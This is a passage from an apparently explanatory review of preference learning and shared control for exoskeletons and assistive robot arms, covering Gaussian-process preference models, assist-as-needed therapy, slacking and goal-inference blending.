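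Participants used a thumbstick to adjust when the backward push began and peaked, when it gave way to the forward push, and when the forward push peaked. A screen showed them the torque curve, and they stopped when they felt they had found their preferred setting. The search took 10.9 minutes on average and at most 16.2. A typical participant tried about 30 settings and spent about 19 seconds on each. One person tried 111 in a similar total time, at about six seconds each.

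Preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of the stride. Walking with the chosen setting took 16.6% less energy than walking in the device while it applied no torque. Schäfer and colleagues estimate a 13.1% reduction compared with not wearing the device, but they did not measure this. They asked participants to find a preferred setting "that reduces walking effort", so people were not tuning for comfort alone.

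The energy saving does not explain why people settled on such different timings. When the researchers moved one timing at a time by up to 8% of the stride, the saving did not change significantly. Participants may have chosen a timing for comfort, or may have stopped at the first setting that seemed good enough.

The researchers also measured the sense of agency, the feeling of making a movement oneself. Each participant walked for a minute with no torque and a minute with the assistance they had chosen, then rated their agreement with four statements, including "I felt as if I was controlling the movements of the exoskeleton." On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.80 with no torque and 0.49 with the chosen assistance, and it fell for all but one participant.

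So people can choose how a device helps them and still feel less in control when it does. The study did not measure agency with settings chosen by someone else, so it is unclear whether choosing their own settings reduced the loss of agency. The participants were also beginners, and nobody had told them what the exoskeleton would do in each condition. With practice, they might learn to predict its pushes and feel more in control.

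### Modelling what one person likes

Ruth won't try all 775 combinations of torque and timing, so software that learns from her answers has to estimate how much she would like the rest. The result is a preference landscape, a model of how much one user likes each possible setting. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) builds this landscape with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a whole surface from a few observations by assuming that nearby points have similar heights. The height at setting x, written f(x), is how much the user likes that setting.

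Before Ruth has answered anything, the model assumes that her liking for two settings is correlated as follows:

correlation = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the settings, as a fraction of the available range, and ℓ is a length scale that the programmer chooses. Baek and colleagues used ℓ = 0.30 in their simulations. With that value, two settings a tenth of the range apart have a correlation of 0.95, and two settings six-tenths apart have a correlation of 0.14. If the torque can go from 8 to 20 newton-metres, evidence that Ruth likes 12 is also strong evidence about 13, but says little about 19.

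People hesitate and make mistakes, so the model also needs a rule for how liking turns into answers. Suppose that Ruth compares settings A and B, and let Δ = f(A) − f(B). Then

- P(she prefers A) = Φ((Δ − ε) / σ)
- P(she prefers B) = Φ((−Δ − ε) / σ)
- P(she reports a tie) = 1 − P(she prefers A) − P(she prefers B)

Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve falls below z. The noise, σ, is how unreliable the user's judgement is, and the indifference threshold, ε, is how big a difference must be before she tends to report it. Baek and colleagues set σ = 0.20 and ε = 0.15.

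Suppose Ruth likes A more than B by 0.30. The probability that she picks A is Φ((0.30 − 0.15) / 0.20) = Φ(0.75), or about 77%. The probability that she picks B is Φ((−0.30 − 0.15) / 0.20) = Φ(−2.25), or about 1%. She reports a tie about 21% of the time. If she liked both equally, she would report a tie about 55% of the time and name a favourite she didn't have the other 45%.

The software then looks for a smooth landscape that makes Ruth's answers probable. It can also use ratings. Participants rated each setting "unacceptable", "ambiguous" or "acceptable", and the software turned these ratings into extra comparisons in which an acceptable setting is preferred to an ambiguous one. Ratings counted half as much as direct comparisons. For each setting, the model gives a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty, which is large in regions that Ruth hasn't tried.

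### Sharing answers across walking speeds

Ruth may want a different push when she walks faster. Baek and colleagues made walking speed another dimension of the landscape, so an answer at one speed counts more at similar speeds than at very different ones. This is a compromise between starting again at each speed, which would take a lot of her time, and pooling all her answers regardless of speed.

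To test this, the researchers had six healthy adults try 101 ankle profiles at each of three speeds, from 1.00 to 1.50 metres per second. At higher speeds, participants tended to prefer stronger and earlier pushes. The researchers used all the answers to build a reference landscape for each person and speed, then checked how well each method could reproduce it from five settings per speed. Separate models reached an average correlation of 0.64 with the reference, and the shared model reached 0.72. A separate model would have needed about eight settings per speed to match the shared model.

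The gain was smaller for an elbow exoskeleton, which six people used to lift weights under five combinations of load and prior exercise. The correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.53, and a separate model would have needed about six settings instead of five.

Sharing answers across speeds can help more when someone has a long history with the device. When the researchers gave the shared model every ankle answer from the other two speeds, plus five at the new speed, the correlation reached 0.78. If Ruth had tuned her exoskeleton for slow walking and then got faster, her old answers could save her some of the work of retuning it.

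But in simulations where preferences changed abruptly from one condition to the next, sharing old answers between conditions gave worse estimates than starting again. When the preferences in different conditions were completely unrelated, sharing lowered the average correlation by 0.12 and led to slightly worse recommendations. In the elbow data, the shared model did worse than separate models once it had 16 or more settings per condition.

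The elbow result is weaker evidence of harm than the simulations. The reference came from only 26 trials per condition, so a separate model trained on 16 to 20 of them used most of the same data. The shared model also remained better at predicting answers the researchers had held back. Either way, a device could check whether Ruth's old answers predict her first few new ones, and give the old ones less weight if they don't.

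Baek and colleagues ran all these tests on recorded answers. No participant used a setting that the shared model had picked, so the study does not show that sharing would give people help they like better.

### Choosing the next question

Bayesian optimization, which the previous section introduced as a way to reduce metabolic cost, can also use a preference landscape to decide what the user should try next. Xiao-Yin Liu, Guotao Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, give each candidate setting the score

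score(x) = m(x) + √β · c(x),

where m(x) is how much the model predicts the user will like the setting, c(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and β controls how much the uncertainty counts. With a large β, the software offers settings it knows little about. With a small β, it stays near settings that the user already seems to like. In this method β shrinks by 1% after each round, so the search gradually becomes less adventurous. About 90% of the candidates come from around the current favourites and the rest come from anywhere within preset limits, which reduces the risk of getting stuck.

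The researchers tested the method on five healthy adults who already knew the device, a 3.8 kg hip exoskeleton. Six numbers described the torque profile by giving the timing and size of the torque at three points in the stride. At each of three treadmill speeds, participants made 20 comparisons and then, without being told that the tuning had ended, chose between the optimized profile and random ones. They picked the optimized profile 90.7% of the time. Tuning and checking together took about 21 minutes.

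Walking with the optimized profile took 14.5% to 15.4% less energy than walking with the device switched off. Compared with walking without the device, it took 8.6% to 13.0% less energy on the treadmill and 4.5% less on an 800-metre outdoor route. Only two or three of the five people took part in these measurements.

Twenty answers are very few for six settings. Even if each setting had only ten possible values, there would be a million combinations, about as many as 20 perfect yes-or-no answers can distinguish. The method therefore depends heavily on the assumption that similar settings feel similar.

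Lee and colleagues' optimized profiles also beat random ones, which is a fairly easy test. Xiao-Yin Liu and colleagues found that people chose the optimized profile less reliably when the random one resembled it. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) instead compared each person's final profile with altered versions of it. After 12 comparisons, with 20 seconds of walking for each option, the eight healthy participants preferred their final profiles to the altered ones. But the alterations were large, changing peak torques by 2 newton-metres when the whole range was only 5 to 8 newton-metres.

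Ramella and colleagues also used a simpler model of preference, a weighted sum of six features of the torque curve. Unlike a Gaussian process, this model can't represent someone who likes a medium push best, because its score always rises towards one end of each feature's range.

A better test of personalisation would compare Ruth's profile with one tuned for somebody else. If she liked both equally, the tuning might have found a generally good profile, but there would be little evidence that it had adapted the profile to her in particular.

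### When the answers mislead

These models assume that a person's preferences stay fixed across all their answers in one condition. That may be reasonable for 20 minutes, but less so for a device that someone wears for years. In Ingraham and colleagues' study, people new to exoskeletons chose higher torques as the experiment went on. People who already knew about the technology, including some who had only heard of it, chose higher torques than the newcomers did, according to Exoskeleton Report. Expectations may therefore affect preferences even before practice does.

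The order of trials may matter too. Baek and colleagues think badly timed strong pushes may have put some participants off strong pushes later. If Ruth has one alarming trial on her first morning, a model that never discounts old answers will keep marking down similar settings long after she has got used to the device. The software could give older answers less weight and sometimes offer her a setting she once rejected, unless she had called it painful.

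Ruth may also be unable to feel the difference between two settings. Eight of Schäfer and colleagues' participants made changes as small as 0.5% of the stride, which is about five milliseconds and hard to perceive. They seemed most sensitive to the timing of the torque's change from backward to forward, perhaps because bad timing there makes the device oppose the leg. If Ruth has to choose between settings that feel the same, her choice will be close to random, but the software will still record it as a preference.

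One solution is to offer only options that differ noticeably. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) starts from CMA-ES, a search method that researchers have used to reduce the metabolic energy users expend. On its own, CMA-ES tends to offer options that are too alike. The paper's method draws many candidates, sorts them into clusters and offers the centre of each, so the options stay distinct while still improving. Users preferred this method to the alternatives, but they were teaching a robot arm and a small social robot, not devices they wore.

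People who tune a device by hand may not explore enough settings. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, participants changed only one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases, and some moved a timing in only one direction from where it started. The average participant tried a range of 11% to 16% of the stride for each timing, while the group covered 22% to 32%.

Every participant started with the switch from backward to forward torque at 50% of the stride, and their final choices averaged 44.2%. Schäfer and colleagues compare this average with results of 38.7% and 32.6% from two earlier studies that minimized metabolic energy use. Participants may have preferred a later switch, or they may have stopped too close to where they began. Random starting points would help separate these explanations. Schäfer and colleagues also suggest that software could guide the search, for instance by recommending settings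 while the user stays in control of them.

### Users with reduced sensation or speech

The participants in the CoSpar, Ingraham, Ramella, Schäfer, Baek and Xiao-Yin Liu studies had no disability that affected their walking, so these results show little about how well preference learning would work for Ruth. There is some reason for caution, because the prosthesis user in Welker and colleagues' study ranked the setting optimized for his comfort last.

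A stroke can dull the feeling in a leg, and some people with spinal cord injuries can't feel their legs at all. This could make their answers noisier, which means a larger σ in the response formula. If Ruth still liked A more than B by 0.30 but her σ were 0.60 instead of 0.20, she would pick A 60% of the time and B 23% of the time. Baek and colleagues used the same noise value for every participant. Software that did the same, and kept σ at 0.20 for Ruth, would put her chance of wrongly picking B at about 1 in 80 instead of 23%, so it would give her mistakes far too much weight.

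A clinician could check for this by asking Ruth the same question on several occasions. If her answers kept changing, the software should use a higher noise value, offer settings that differ more, and ask more questions. But more questions require more walking, and 20 minutes on a treadmill may already be too much for her. She may also judge the device by other signs, such as how steady her upper body feels. Her preference would still be real, but the clinician would learn little from it about pressure on a part of her foot that she can't feel.

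A stroke can also cause aphasia, a loss of language that can make it hard to speak or to understand a question. In the experiments by Ramella and by Baek, participants told the experimenter what they preferred. Someone with aphasia might do better with two large buttons, pictures or a nod. Using a thumbstick doesn't involve speech, but it requires a working hand and some understanding of what the controls do. Unlike ratings, comparisons require the user to remember how the last setting felt.

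Software must also distinguish a user who feels no difference between two settings from one who hasn't answered. When a participant in Xiao-Yin Liu and colleagues' study had no preference, the algorithm recorded one vote for each option. This left its estimate of what the person liked unchanged but made the model more certain. That is reasonable if the two settings felt the same. But if Ruth couldn't find the words in time and the software recorded her silence as indifference, the model's certainty about her preferences would increase even though she had given it no information.

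Xiao-Yin Liu and colleagues suggest that, in rehabilitation, the preference model could also use clinicians' evaluations. That might help when a patient can't answer many questions, but the software should store the clinicians' evaluations separately from the patient's answers. Otherwise, it might label a profile as the patient's preference when it is really the therapist's.

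## What if comfort, measured benefit and therapy disagree?

People don't always prefer the help that saves them the most energy. Young, Foss and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, compared preferences with breath measurements in ten able-bodied adults, aged 21 on average. Participants walked on a treadmill in a hip exoskeleton driven by compressed air, which gave each leg one burst of help per stride. The researchers tested bursts that pushed the thigh backwards and bursts that pulled it forwards, each at four starting points in the stride. In a ninth condition, the device was off. Each condition lasted ten minutes, in random order. While walking, participants nodded or shook their heads to show whether they preferred the current condition to the one before.

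The best-timed backward push cut metabolic energy use by an average of 8.4% compared with walking with the device off, and the best-timed forward pull cut it by 6.1%. Yet nine of the ten people preferred the forward pull. A regression also found no relation between energy use and people's preferences among different timings of the same kind of help (p = 0.752). Participants did tend to prefer some help to none, and that help usually saved them energy.

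### Misjudgement or different priorities?

Young and colleagues offer two explanations. People may be unable to sense how much energy they are using, or they may care about something else, such as feeling stable or comfortable.

Whether a designer should let software pick the setting that saves Ruth the most energy depends on why she prefers a different one. If she wants to save energy but can't feel which setting does so, the software helps her get what she wants. If she prefers her setting because it feels steadier, the software takes away steadiness she values to save energy, which she cares about less.

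An experimenter could test whether people had misjudged their effort or valued steadiness by showing them how much energy each setting used and asking them to choose again. Those who had only misjudged their effort should switch, while those who valued steadiness should mostly keep their original setting. Young and colleagues did not try this. Ingraham and colleagues found that people who knew about exoskeletons chose higher torques, which suggests that information can affect choices, but those people may have differed in other ways too.

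Some of the differences may also have been too small to feel. The worst-timed backward push still saved 3.8%, so the gap between best and worst was under five percentage points, and Welker and colleagues put the error of their breath measurements at 2% to 3%. Participants also had to compare each condition with a walk they had already finished. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from measurement error and imperfect memory.

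The study shows that asking healthy people which setting they prefer is a poor way to find the one that saves the most energy, but it doesn't show that their preferences were wrong.

### Slacking

In therapy, a patient may benefit from work that is uncomfortable and takes more energy. If Ruth's exoskeleton reduces the energy she uses to walk to the shops, it is doing its job, but the same reduction in a therapy session may mean she has stopped trying. The tendency to reduce effort when a robot supplies the force is called slacking.

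People can slack without being lazy or deciding to. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke*, a review of computer models of recovery, describes a model in which people adapt to an outside force by balancing movement errors against the effort of avoiding them. If a robot keeps the errors small, people can make less effort and still move accurately.

Too much help may also reduce motivation. Balasubramanian (2026), in *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, proposes that patients get bored and try less when a robot makes an exercise too easy. Some evidence suggests that help can also increase motivation, but Balasubramanian suspects that this benefit ends once the robot has removed most of the challenge.

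Slacking may slow recovery. In a modelling study by Casadio and Sanguineti that Balasubramanian cites, patients who slacked more had smaller gains in arm movement. This is only a correlation, and patients with worse impairments might both rely more on the robot and recover less.

### How a robot can fade its help

Assist-as-needed controllers are meant to prevent slacking by giving no more help than the patient needs. Some put virtual walls around a target path, so the leg moves freely near the path and meets a force only when it strays. Others change the help from one repetition to the next, adding more after a large error and gradually reducing it when errors are small.

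A robot that fades its help too slowly can end up doing most of the work. Suppose that a movement demands 10 units of force. The robot supplies P and the user supplies E, so the remaining error is 10 − P − E. On each repetition, both keep a fraction of their previous force, called the retention, and add 0.2 times the error:

- new P = (robot's retention × old P) + 0.2 × error
- new E = (0.95 × old E) + 0.2 × error

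The forces settle when each side loses as much through forgetting as it adds in response to the error. If the robot's retention is 0.99, it loses 0.01P each time, so P settles at 20 times the error. The user loses 0.05E, so E settles at 4 times the error. P, E and the error must add up to 10, so the error is 10/25, or 0.4. The robot therefore supplies 8 units and the user 1.6.

| | Robot's help | User's effort | Remaining error |
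|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Robot retention 0.99 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Robot retention 0.80 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 1.7 |

With the slow-fading robot, the user eventually does a fifth of the work she would do alone. If both forces begin at zero, her effort rises to about 4.2 by the sixth repetition, then falls towards 1.6 over the next hundred or so. During that decline the error shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4, so a therapist who watched only her accuracy would think she was improving.

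*Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy* (Kim, Moon and Choi, 2026) describes the same problem in real controllers that adjust their help according to error alone. It proposes a controller with separate settings for the robot's help and for how strongly it responds to the user's participation.

Withdrawing the help faster gets more effort from the user but leaves a larger error, 1.7 instead of 0.4. That might mean missing a target in a reaching game or stumbling while walking.

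These numbers are only an illustration. They simplify a model from *Human-robot cooperative movement training* (Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer, 2007), which used measurements of how healthy people adapt to a force on the leg. On average, those people retained 0.76 of their muscle force from one step to the next. Emken and colleagues derived the controller that would minimize a weighted sum of the walker's error and the robot's force. With the weights they chose, the robot retains only 0.40 of its help. For any positive weight on the robot's force, the robot must retain a smaller fraction of its force than the user does, or "out forget" the human, as they put it.

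They tested this on ten unimpaired volunteers. A robot attached to the shin pushed the leg upwards during each step with a force of about 6% of body weight, to simulate an impairment, and then helped by cancelling part of that push. At first the help never faded completely, partly because the controller was reacting to ordinary variation in step height. When the researchers made it ignore errors within each person's normal range, the help faded to zero and the volunteers learned to counter the whole push.

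Four of the volunteers also worked with the robot's retention set to 0.90, higher than the average person's. The robot eventually cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and these volunteers learned much less about countering it themselves.

Emken and colleagues point out that people may learn more slowly with assist-as-needed help than with none, even when the controller is well tuned, because they meet the full difficulty of the task only gradually. The researchers therefore recommend such help mainly for tasks in which large errors would be dangerous or discouraging. Their volunteers adapted within tens of steps, while recovery from a stroke takes months, so it is uncertain whether the same equations describe rehabilitation.

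Another approach has the user provide the assistance. *Evaluating self-assistance during functional reach with a passive hydrostatic exoskeleton* studies an unpowered device that lets a person use their stronger arm to move the weaker one. Earlier work on a similar device found that users slacked less than with a powered one, but coordinating both arms may make the exercise harder.

### Does it improve recovery?

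Most trials of robot therapy can't answer this question because they compare it with ordinary therapy, which differs in many ways besides lacking the robot's help. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of effectiveness of robotic therapy* pooled 13 such trials in stroke patients and found a moderate advantage for robots. But patients who train with a robot may also do more repetitions or get more feedback.

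Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, looked only for randomized trials in which both groups did similar training and differed mainly in the robot's help. They found 13, with 369 participants in total. Nine of these, with 272 stroke survivors, reported scores on the Fugl-Meyer scale, which rates arm movement out of 66. In the pooled results, groups with the more helpful or more responsive robot improved by 0.425 standard deviations more than the comparison groups. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.007 to 0.858, so the true effect could be anywhere from none to large, and Choudhuri and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

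The pooled figure also mixes different questions. One of the two trials with by far the largest effects compared help that followed the patient's intention to move with help that did not, which says little about how much help a robot should give. The trials that bear most directly on assist-as-needed training are small:

- In 38 people with mild impairment long after a stroke, assist-as-needed reaching practice improved scores by 4 points, compared with 2 points for constant guidance. The difference was statistically significant.
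- In 14 people with incomplete spinal cord injuries, assist-as-needed help and a fixed pattern of help that the patient triggered gave no significantly different results.
- In 22 stroke survivors, those who trained with assist-as-needed forces improved by 1.1 points and those who trained without them by 1.0.
- In 30 stroke survivors who practised finger movements, a robot gave one group enough help to succeed 82% of the time and the other enough to succeed 55% of the time. They improved by 2.7 and 2.2 points, which was not a significant difference.

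The last result fits poorly with the theory of slacking, which predicts that people who get more help will gain less. If anything, the group with more help did slightly better and seemed more motivated. Nine sessions may be too few for slacking to do much harm, or succeeding may encourage people enough to make up for it.

In *Effect of assist-as-needed robotic gait training on the gait pattern post stroke*, Alingh, Fleerkotte and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned stroke patients to six weeks of conventional therapy, with or without sessions in a treadmill robot called LOPES II. The patients were in hospital rehabilitation and less than ten weeks past their stroke. Over the six weeks, the researchers cut the robot's general guidance from an average of 61% to 22%. They analysed 32 people and found no overall advantage for the robot, although the robot group had 19% more training sessions.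 Both groups walked faster after the training, and faster still four months later.

One subgroup did better with the robot. Among 12 patients working on lifting the foot clear of the ground, the median bend of the weaker knee after four months had risen from 32° to 52° in the robot group and fallen from 42° to 34° in the other group. Because each group had six people and several outcomes were tested, this result supports running another trial more than buying the robot.

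The case for assist-as-needed training therefore rests more on theory than on results. It may well work better than having a robot move a passive limb, but there is little evidence that it helps people recover more than other active practice.

### A recent controller and its goal

In *Assist-as-needed Hip Exoskeleton Control*, Qian, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built a controller that compares the two hips instead of following a preset path. If the weaker leg swings less far forward than the other, or reaches its furthest point at the wrong time, the exoskeleton adjusts its help on the next stride. Bayesian optimization tunes how strongly the controller responds to each kind of error, using a score that rewards symmetry and penalizes torque from the device. Once the asymmetry is within the range of normal walking, only the torque affects the score.

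Five healthy people tried the exoskeleton with an elastic rope pulling back on one thigh. The rope made their two hip angles differ by 12° at the forward end of the swing, and the tuned exoskeleton reduced this difference to less than 3°. Tuning took about six minutes on average. With the tuned assistance, the peak turning force at the restrained hip, which the researchers used as a measure of participation, was 23% higher than with the rope and no assistance.

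That rise reflects the wearer's own effort only if the calculation removes the exoskeleton's share, because motion capture and a force-sensing treadmill give the total turning force at a joint. Healthy people also have reserve strength that a stroke survivor may lack. Qian and colleagues say that the controller still needs testing on stroke patients.

Their stated aim is to restore a "normal and symmetric gait". They assume that stroke patients need this, and many disabled people and disability scholars would want to know who chose that aim.

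### Is a normal walk the right goal?

Disability scholars have long objected that rehabilitation and its devices often aim to make people look and move like everyone else. The sociologist Mike Oliver, who used a wheelchair, asked in a 1993 lecture what was so wonderful about walking. The philosopher of technology Ashley Shew uses the word "technoableism" for the attitude that disabled people are problems for technology to fix. On this view, someone who spends hundreds of hours learning to walk more evenly may lose time she would rather have spent getting around quickly in a wheelchair. Designers who treat an unusual walk as an error may also remove something that works. Ruth, for example, may swing her leg out to the side to avoid tripping.

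Clinicians can point to reasons besides appearance for correcting a limp. Alingh and colleagues note that the typical walk after a stroke is associated with slower speed, more falls and less walking outside the home. Qian and colleagues add that an uneven walk can waste energy and overload the stronger leg. A patient who is content with her limp today may have a painful hip in ten years, and early therapy may be her best chance to avoid it.

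The disagreement is partly about evidence. People who limp more may fall more because the same weakness causes both, in which case making their walk look even would not prevent the falls. In Alingh and colleagues' trial, some patients without the robot may have hitched up the hip and swung the leg outwards instead of bending the knee, yet the two groups as a whole made similar gains in walking speed and everyday walking tasks. This gives the critics some support, though four months is too short to show whether compensating in this way wears out a joint.

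A designer can avoid much of the problem by scoring the result the user wants from symmetry. If Ruth wants to stop tripping, the software can aim for more foot clearance, and if she wants to walk further, it can aim for more distance or less fatigue. Symmetry is a sensible target when she values it for its own sake, as some people do, or when there is good evidence that it will protect her joints. But a programmer shouldn't choose it just because it's easy to calculate from two hip sensors.

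### Who should decide?

Imagine that Ruth is ten minutes into a therapy session. The robot has reduced its help because her last few steps were good, and she asks it to help more.

There is a strong case for doing what Ruth asks. She can feel a strap digging in or a knee about to give way, and the robot may have no sensor for either. The measurements may also leave out what matters to her. In ASME's *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need*, Elliott Rouse, one of the researchers behind the Michigan preference studies, argues that if engineers optimize something people can't perceive, such as metabolic rate, people probably won't feel the benefit. If Ruth comes to dislike the robot enough, she will stop using it and get no help from it.

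But what she wants at minute ten may conflict with what she wanted when she signed up. Suppose she told her therapist that she hopes to walk to her sister's house without a device, and accepted that the sessions would be tiring. A robot that takes over whenever she tires would be failing to do what she asked. People hire personal trainers for a similar reason, to keep them working when they would rather stop. The argument is especially strong in the case of slacking, because her effort can fall without her wanting it to or even noticing. Software that treated the drop as a request for more help would be deferring to something she never chose.

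The weakness of an advance agreement is that Ruth made it before she knew what the sessions would be like. Her complaint may be passing reluctance or new information about pain or exhaustion. So the agreement should specify how hard the robot may push her and when she and the therapist will review it. She should also be able to change it between sessions without proving that she has a good reason. This assumes that she had the capacity to agree.

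Ruth may be recovering from her first stroke, while her therapist has watched hundreds of people recover and can see her knee snapping back when she can't feel it. In Alingh and colleagues' trial, a rehabilitation physician examined each patient and then chose a training goal from a list of four: clearing the foot, steadying the knee, loading the leg and positioning the foot before it lands. A patient would be unlikely to think of these herself, and steadying her knee may be what Ruth needs to reach her sister's house. But the therapist can know how to steady a knee without knowing whether Ruth would rather work on her hand. The modest trial results are also a reason for therapists to be willing to change their plans.

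Measured outcomes can correct everyone's impressions, including the therapist's. In the trials that Choudhuri and colleagues reviewed, patients generally improved whichever version of the training they got. Ruth and her therapist could easily credit the robot's settings for her improvement, even if she would have improved just as much with different ones. They would need a comparison to tell whether the settings made a difference.

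Still, somebody has to choose what to measure. Balasubramanian cites a review of 90 trials in which robot therapy improved Fugl-Meyer scores by about two points but did not improve people's ability to do things like lift and carry objects. A robot could therefore raise Ruth's score without helping her carry her shopping. Measurements of one person can also make a setting look better than it is. Young and colleagues picked each participant's best of four timings afterward and got average savings of 9.7% and 10.3%, higher than for any single timing. Picking the lowest of four noisy readings would produce some apparent gain even if all four timings were equally good.

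In therapy, it is probably best for Ruth to choose the goal and the therapist to propose how to reach it, with measurements to check whether the plan is working. If she asks for more help during a session, the robot could give it for a few minutes and record that it did, so that she and the therapist can discuss it later. She would lose little training, and repeated requests might mean that the plan is too hard.

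### At home and in the clinic

A device for daily life is different because Ruth uses it to get something else done. If she prefers a gentler push that makes her use more energy, she doesn't have to justify it. The software could tell her that another setting might tire her less and offer a trial, but it shouldn't switch her to that setting just because a model predicts she would use less energy. Slacking isn't a problem here either, since she bought the exoskeleton to reduce her effort.

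Comfort and therapy can conflict when one device provides both everyday help and training. An exoskeleton that gradually reduces its help to exercise its user's leg could be excellent for half an hour in the clinic but infuriating when she is carrying heavy bags home. It could also be dangerous if she relied on help that it no longer gave. She might still want to train at home, and a separate training mode would allow that. She would turn it on herself, knowing that the device would help less and for how long, and it would return to her everyday settings when the session ended.

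## How do user and device share control of a movement?

In shared control, user and device both contribute to the same movement. For example, Ruth's calf muscles and her exoskeleton's motor push off together. But much of the research on dividing the work has used joystick-controlled robot arms mounted on a table or wheelchair. The software typically predicts the user's goal from the first part of the movement, then sets how much the arm will help. Some systems also show the user this prediction.

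### Guessing the goal

Imagine that a user with a wheelchair-mounted arm has a cup and a glass in front of her. She nudges the joystick. The software has a list of possible goals, and it updates the probability of each with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | input) = P(goal) × P(input | goal) / total,

where P(goal) is the probability before the nudge, P(input | goal) is how likely she would be to make that nudge if she wanted that object, and the total is the sum of P(goal) × P(input | goal) over every object on the list.

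Suppose that, before the user pushes the stick, they are equally likely to want the cup or the glass. People who want the cup push the stick this way 60% of the time, and people who want the glass do so 20% of the time. After the push, the probability that the user wants the cup is (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 75%.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Jinwei Liu, Pengfei Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the likelihoods from a simple model of the user. The model scores each possible input by how much closer it would bring the arm to the goal, minus a penalty for effort. The likelihood of an input is proportional to e^(β × score), so a large β represents a user who steers precisely. For someone with a tremor, the programmer should choose a smaller β so that one stray nudge changes the estimate less.

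### Blending two commands

Arbitration is the rule that decides how much of a movement follows the user's command and how much the device's. A common rule is linear blending, which Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, used in the form

command = (1 − a) × user input + a × device input,

where a is between 0 and 1 and increases with the software's confidence in its guess.

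Jinwei Liu and colleagues also increase a as the arm gets closer to the goal. With the settings in their experiments, the rule is

a = 0.4 + 0.4 × c × n,

where c rises from 0 at 60% confidence to 1 at 100%, and n rises from 0 when the arm is far away to 1 when it is close. If the software puts the cup at 75% and the arm is 30% of the workspace away from it, c is 0.375, n is 0.71 and a is 0.51. The device then contributes about half of the movement. It contributes 40% even when its best guess is little better than a coin toss.

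This rule gives the robot full control when the user lets go of the joystick. That is convenient if she sees the arm heading for the right object and wants it to finish the task, but it is the opposite of what she wants if she let go in alarm or because her hand slipped.

Blending can also produce a movement that fits neither the user's plan nor the software's. If the user steers left around a vase and the software steers right, weighting the two commands equally sends the device straight into the vase.

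### An object missing from the list

Suppose the user wants her phone, which is not on the software's list. She pushes the stick in a direction that would be unlikely if she wanted the cup (likelihood 0.03) and even less likely if she wanted the glass (0.01). The probability of the cup is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), which is again 75%.

The more she steers towards her phone, the more strongly the arm pulls towards the cup. Each such nudge is three times as likely if she wants the cup as if she wants the glass, so after three nudges the odds are 27 to 1 and the cup's probability is 96%. At the same distance as before, a rises from 0.51 to 0.66.

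Bayes' rule gives this result because it only compares the listed goals with one another. To detect the problem, the software should also monitor the total in the formula, which measures how well the list as a whole explains what she did. The total is 0.40 in the first example and 0.02 in the second. If the software sorts joystick directions into ten equal sectors, a user who pushed at random would land in any given sector 10% of the time, so a total of 0.02 means the list explains her push worse than random pushing would.

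One simple remedy is to add "something else" to the list, with a likelihood of 0.10 for every direction. If all three options start equally likely, the cup's probability is 67% in the first example. In the second it is only 21%, while "something else" is at 71% and rises to 97% after three nudges. The device can then reduce its share and let her steer. A single strange input could be a tremor, so the software should use several inputs before it changes much.

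It should also monitor whether she keeps pushing against the arm's movement. Counting how often the software's guess changes would not help here, because its top guess is the cup throughout.

This problem is likely to be common outside the laboratory. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Point and Go* that a complete set of possible goals is hard to obtain in practice. Jinwei Liu and colleagues tested their rule with only two objects, both on the list. They did not test what happens when the software is confident but wrong.

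### Switching, delegating and guiding

Other ways of sharing control depend less on guessing. With mode switching, the current standard for wheelchair-mounted arms, the user controls the whole movement herself, a few directions at a time. A joystick typically moves in only two or three directions and an arm can have seven joints, so she moves the gripper in one mode and rotates it in another.

Switching modes is slow, but a better control design can reduce the need for it without predicting the user's goal. Wang and colleagues changed the joystick so that pushing it forward moves the gripper in the direction the gripper is pointing. Eleven non-disabled volunteers used the arm to move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. With the new design, they took 77 seconds on average, compared with 112 seconds in the standard modes, and switched modes 7 times instead of 11.

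Software can also switch control between user and device. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 30 volunteers remotely controlled two robot arms. For ten of them, one arm took over part of the task when the software detected a second of continuous frustration, stress, fatigue or sadness. For another ten, the help followed a geometric rule, and the rest worked unaided. Messages on the screen announced the help, but some participants missed them because they were concentrating on the camera picture, and ended up working against the robot. The group whose help depended on their emotional state reported feeling most in control. However, the software identified that state correctly only 26% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that reading emotions was what helped.

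A user who delegates a subtask hands the device one well-defined part of the job, such as picking up a piece of fruit, and keeps control of the rest. The device may still fail, but she knows its goal because she chose it.

A virtual guide restricts where the user can move without moving anything by itself. The software splits her command into the part that runs along a chosen path and the part that runs across it:

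command = along + k × across.

With k = 0 the arm moves as if on a rail, and with k = 1 it moves freely. A guide that follows the arc of a cupboard door would let the user pull the door open without steering round the curve. She has the advantage of starting and stopping every movement herself, but a guide for the wrong door would still get in her way.

### Showing the user the guess

When the software doesn't show its guess, the user has to work out from the arm's movement whether the guess is correct. Belsare and colleagues tested several ways of showing it. They recruited 25 people on a university campus to stack a shelf and sort recycling with a robot arm, which they steered with a game controller. In some conditions, a screen or a voice gave the software's current guess, and in others it also gave the probabilities of several objects.

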